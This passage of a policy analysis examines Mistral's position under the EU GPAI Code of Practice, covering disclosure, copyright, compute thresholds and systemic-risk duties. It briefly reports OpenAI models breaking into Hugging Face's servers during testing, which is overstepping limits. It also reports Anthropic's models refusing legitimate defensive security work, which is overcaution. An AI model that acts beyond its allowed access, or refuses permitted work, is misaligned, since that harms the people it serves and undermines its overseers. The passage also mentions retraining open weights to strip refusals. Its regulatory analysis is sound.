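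The German benchmark *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows an even smaller difference. It assessed 39 models for the federal printing company Bundesdruckerei, using 21 questions based largely on the Code's documentation form. Two team members scored each answer from 0 to 2, based on providers' websites, model cards and technical papers. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42, and the rest averaged 26.3.

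That 1.3-point gap is smaller than the 2 points a model receives because its developer signed the Code. Without the question about signing, models from signatories would average 25.6 and fall slightly behind. They also did worse on training data, earning 45.1% of the available points against 51.2% for models from non-signatories. The sample includes models released before the Code existed, and the non-signatories include more research labs that publish their models' weights. Dalerci and colleagues concluded that signing did not lead to more openness about training data or computing costs.

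A fair test would follow the same companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that did not. None of these studies does that. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

### Copyright disputes and the proposed levy

The gaps in Mistral's disclosures matter most when someone accuses it of using protected work unlawfully. Mistral faced copyright allegations over Mistral Large 3 in February 2026. The paragraph that Open Future had reproduced two months earlier could not have settled them, because Mistral named its own products as sources of user data but did not identify any of the websites or licensed datasets it had used.

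EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. To judge a particular case, a court would need to know where the copy came from and when the company made it. Outsiders can prompt a model to see whether it reproduces a protected text, but even a close match does not show which website or dataset supplied it. A complete public summary would narrow the possible sources but would not identify the one used, because the template does not cover individual works.

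Arthur Mensch has criticised the opt-out system and proposed a levy. Many EU countries already have levies on blank storage media and copying devices, which compensate rightsholders for private copying without tracing each copy. A similar scheme for AI would avoid much of the difficulty of identifying whose work is in a training set, although someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

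For Mistral, a predictable payment could be easier to manage than a stream of individual claims. Rightsholders have more reason to be wary. They complained that the draft Code did not help them exercise and enforce their rights, and a levy that replaced the opt-out would take away their right to refuse. If the opt-out stayed, developers would still have to identify and respect each reservation, so the levy would not make compliance much simpler.

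### The AI Office's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies that received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so it is not known whether Mistral was one of them.

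The AI Accountability Lab, which has shared its findings with officials, says the office is also looking into whether providers have complied with the rules on public summaries. The European Commission has said the office will not check whether a company used a particular work, but may check whether a provider filled in the template correctly and ask for corrections. Officials could identify omissions such as Mistral's missing crawler names and domain list without seeing any of its training data.

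## Safety and security: whether the chapter applies to Mistral's models

Mistral signed the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, but the company does not classify Mistral Large 3 or its Medium 3 models as having systemic risk. If Mistral is right, the chapter does not currently apply to those models. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, is harder to classify.

### What a covered provider has to do

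*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, in which a company defines "risk tiers", measurable levels of dangerous capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. The company also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

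For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It always has to assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
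- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The company continues monitoring after release, when independent evaluators normally get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

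Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary hold the model back or withdraw it. Companies have a lot of discretion because they choose their own risk tiers. But CSET pointed out that setting the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release.

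The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting early access to vetted users, and protecting the weights from theft. By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision and contains the test results. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

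The company must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that the whole process works. Under the arrangement the drafters presume adequate, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. This part of the chapter has proved hard to interpret, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for it.

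Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### How Mistral classifies its models

Mistral's governance website gives each model a legal classification. It lists both versions of Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and uses the same label for Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5. Neither page mentions systemic risk.

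The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a GPAI model with systemic risk. So if Large 3 is not in that class, Mistral does not owe the AI Office a Model Report on it. The same is true for any model outside the class from xAI, which signed only this chapter.

Mistral made these classifications itself and does not publish the computing figures needed to check them. It does not appear to have published a classification for Large 4.

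### What the arithmetic shows

An outsider can at least work out how much training text would take each model past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Large 3 and Large 4 are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Mistral (2025) gave Large 3 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Mistral gave Large 4 a trillion, with 49 billion active. Only the active parameters go into the usual formula:

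training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Large 3 would reach 10^25 floating-point operations after training on about 41 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 billion)). The older Mistral Large 2 is "dense", so it uses all its parameters for every token. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists its size as 123 billion parameters and its training data as undisclosed. The tracker also lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B as trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which is a realistic figure for comparison.

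| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Compute with 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 5.3 × 10^24 |

Large 2, the oldest model, would therefore have needed the least training text to reach the threshold. Large 3 would have needed more than twice as much text as Qwen 2.5 was trained on, so Mistral's label for it is plausible. If Large 2 did exceed the threshold, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply.

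The formula covers one pass through the training text. Under the guidelines, the European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the true total is higher. This matters most for Large 4, which Mistral trained further with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that work, and every attempt takes computation.

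Counting is also difficult in principle. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the lack of standard methods for complex architectures and the difficulty of verifying what companies declare.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. If they achieved 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, they would have needed about three months to reach the threshold. The 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips used for Large 4 are each about two and a half times as fast and would have needed only about a month. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral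 says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), but it was still large enough to reach the threshold. Whether it did depends on how long Mistral ran it, which the company has not said.

Outside estimates do not establish whether the chapter applies to Mistral's models. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed that the first Mistral Large cost more than $10 million to train, and he treated $10 million as roughly the cost of reaching the EU threshold. Such figures can be rough; for *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI had to infer the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores.

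A public summary of training content would not help much either, because the top range on the form, which Mistral AI ticked for Ministral 3 8B, covers models trained on 11 trillion tokens as well as models trained on 50 trillion.

### What would follow if Large 4 is covered

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a company should estimate a model's total training compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral expected Large 4 to exceed the threshold, it should therefore have notified the Commission well before October.

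The chapter's own deadlines would also have passed. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October, which probably counts as placing the model on the market, so it would have had to approve its Framework at least two weeks earlier, by 22 September. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim report first. That extension would have moved the report's deadline to 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights.

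The version it released on 29 October also differed from the preview. Mistral said that three more weeks of reinforcement learning had raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. The Code gives a material change in capability through further training as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, and a company must finish such an update before releasing the changed model.

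Mistral could instead have argued that Large 4 is not a model with systemic risk. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* describes two arguments, that a model lacks "high-impact capabilities" or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On Terminal-Bench, Large 4 was well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9%.

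Mistral's marketing would make that argument harder to make in cybersecurity. The company said the preview ranked among the top five models on an independent index of finding and fixing software flaws. On one of the index's tests, which involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, Mistral reported a score of 82%, the highest of any model. Several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task, so Large 4's top position partly reflects the fact that it did not refuse, which also matters when assessing cyber risk.

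No Framework, Model Report or notification from Mistral appears to be public. This is not necessarily a breach. If none of Mistral's models is in the systemic-risk class, none of these documents is due. If Large 4 is in the class, Mistral would send them to the AI Office and would have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticised this condition because it limits outside scrutiny. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a signatory with nothing to report from one that has reported everything in private.

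### What Mistral has disclosed about safety

Mistral published little about its safety work before the Code took effect, according to Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index. The index gave Mistral Medium 3 no points for disclosing which risks the company had considered, how it had tested for them, who outside the company had evaluated the model, what level of risk would stop a release, or what safeguards it had added in training. It gave the model a point for disclosing measures against theft of the weights. The scores measure disclosure, so Mistral may have done tests that it did not publish.

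Outside tests of Mistral's older models have produced mixed results. Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that in May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI found Pixtral-Large 60 times more prone to produce child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates a different model, combined with a filter on its answers, "Very Good" in French, the second-best of five grades. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

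Mistral has said more about Large 4. Before releasing the weights, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. It reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate among the open models it compared. This is useful evidence on one of the four risks, but it does not cover the other three.

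OpenAI, which also signed the whole Code, has published much more. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that covers all four risks, model reporting, security and incident response. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published in July, describes how this framework fits with the company's earlier safety framework and the system cards it publishes with major models. These documents are OpenAI's own account and do not prove that its safeguards work. OpenAI also wrote the framework partly to meet a California law that requires large developers to publish one, so the EU Code is not the only reason for its openness. Still, OpenAI has shown that a signatory can explain its process publicly without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

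### Compute thresholds and open weights

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate compute before training a model. This is especially useful for open-weight models. The chapter calls for companies to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so any check on an open-weight model has to come before release to do much good.

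The compute threshold is flawed because compute is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. Leaving the compute used to train a parent model out of a distilled model's total makes the proxy even less reliable.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Epoch AI's *Model counts* estimates that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, will grow from one in early 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027. The threshold can therefore miss efficient models while covering others that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission can correct both problems by adding or removing individual models,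 provided it knows enough about them.

Compute also doesn't measure how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the 96.6% refusal rate holds only for unaltered copies. The chapter requires safeguards that are robust enough against such retraining, given how the company releases the model, and suggests holding back the weights at first. Mistral held back Large 4's weights for just over three weeks.

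Mistral argues for open weights on the grounds that defenders need models that will not refuse their requests or become unavailable. There is good evidence for the first point. Nolan reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Models can also become unavailable, as when a US export-control order cut off two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks that June. Stock argued that a model cannot be cut off this way once its weights are public.

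But the feature that prevents customers from being cut off also prevents attackers from being cut off. OpenAI instead offers its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which aims to support legitimate defenders while reducing misuse. This keeps some control over who uses the strongest cyber tools, but customers still depend on OpenAI and the US government for access.

Mistral could reply that Large 4 gives attackers little they could not already download. Stock called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's own comparison it scored 51% on the cyber index, while the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57%. This argument has limited weight under the Code. A company does not have to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is freely available, but it must still assess and reduce the risk of misuse. It can do less of that work only by comparing its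 model with one that qualifies as a safe reference, and a rival's recent release would normally have to go through the chapter's full risk assessment to qualify.
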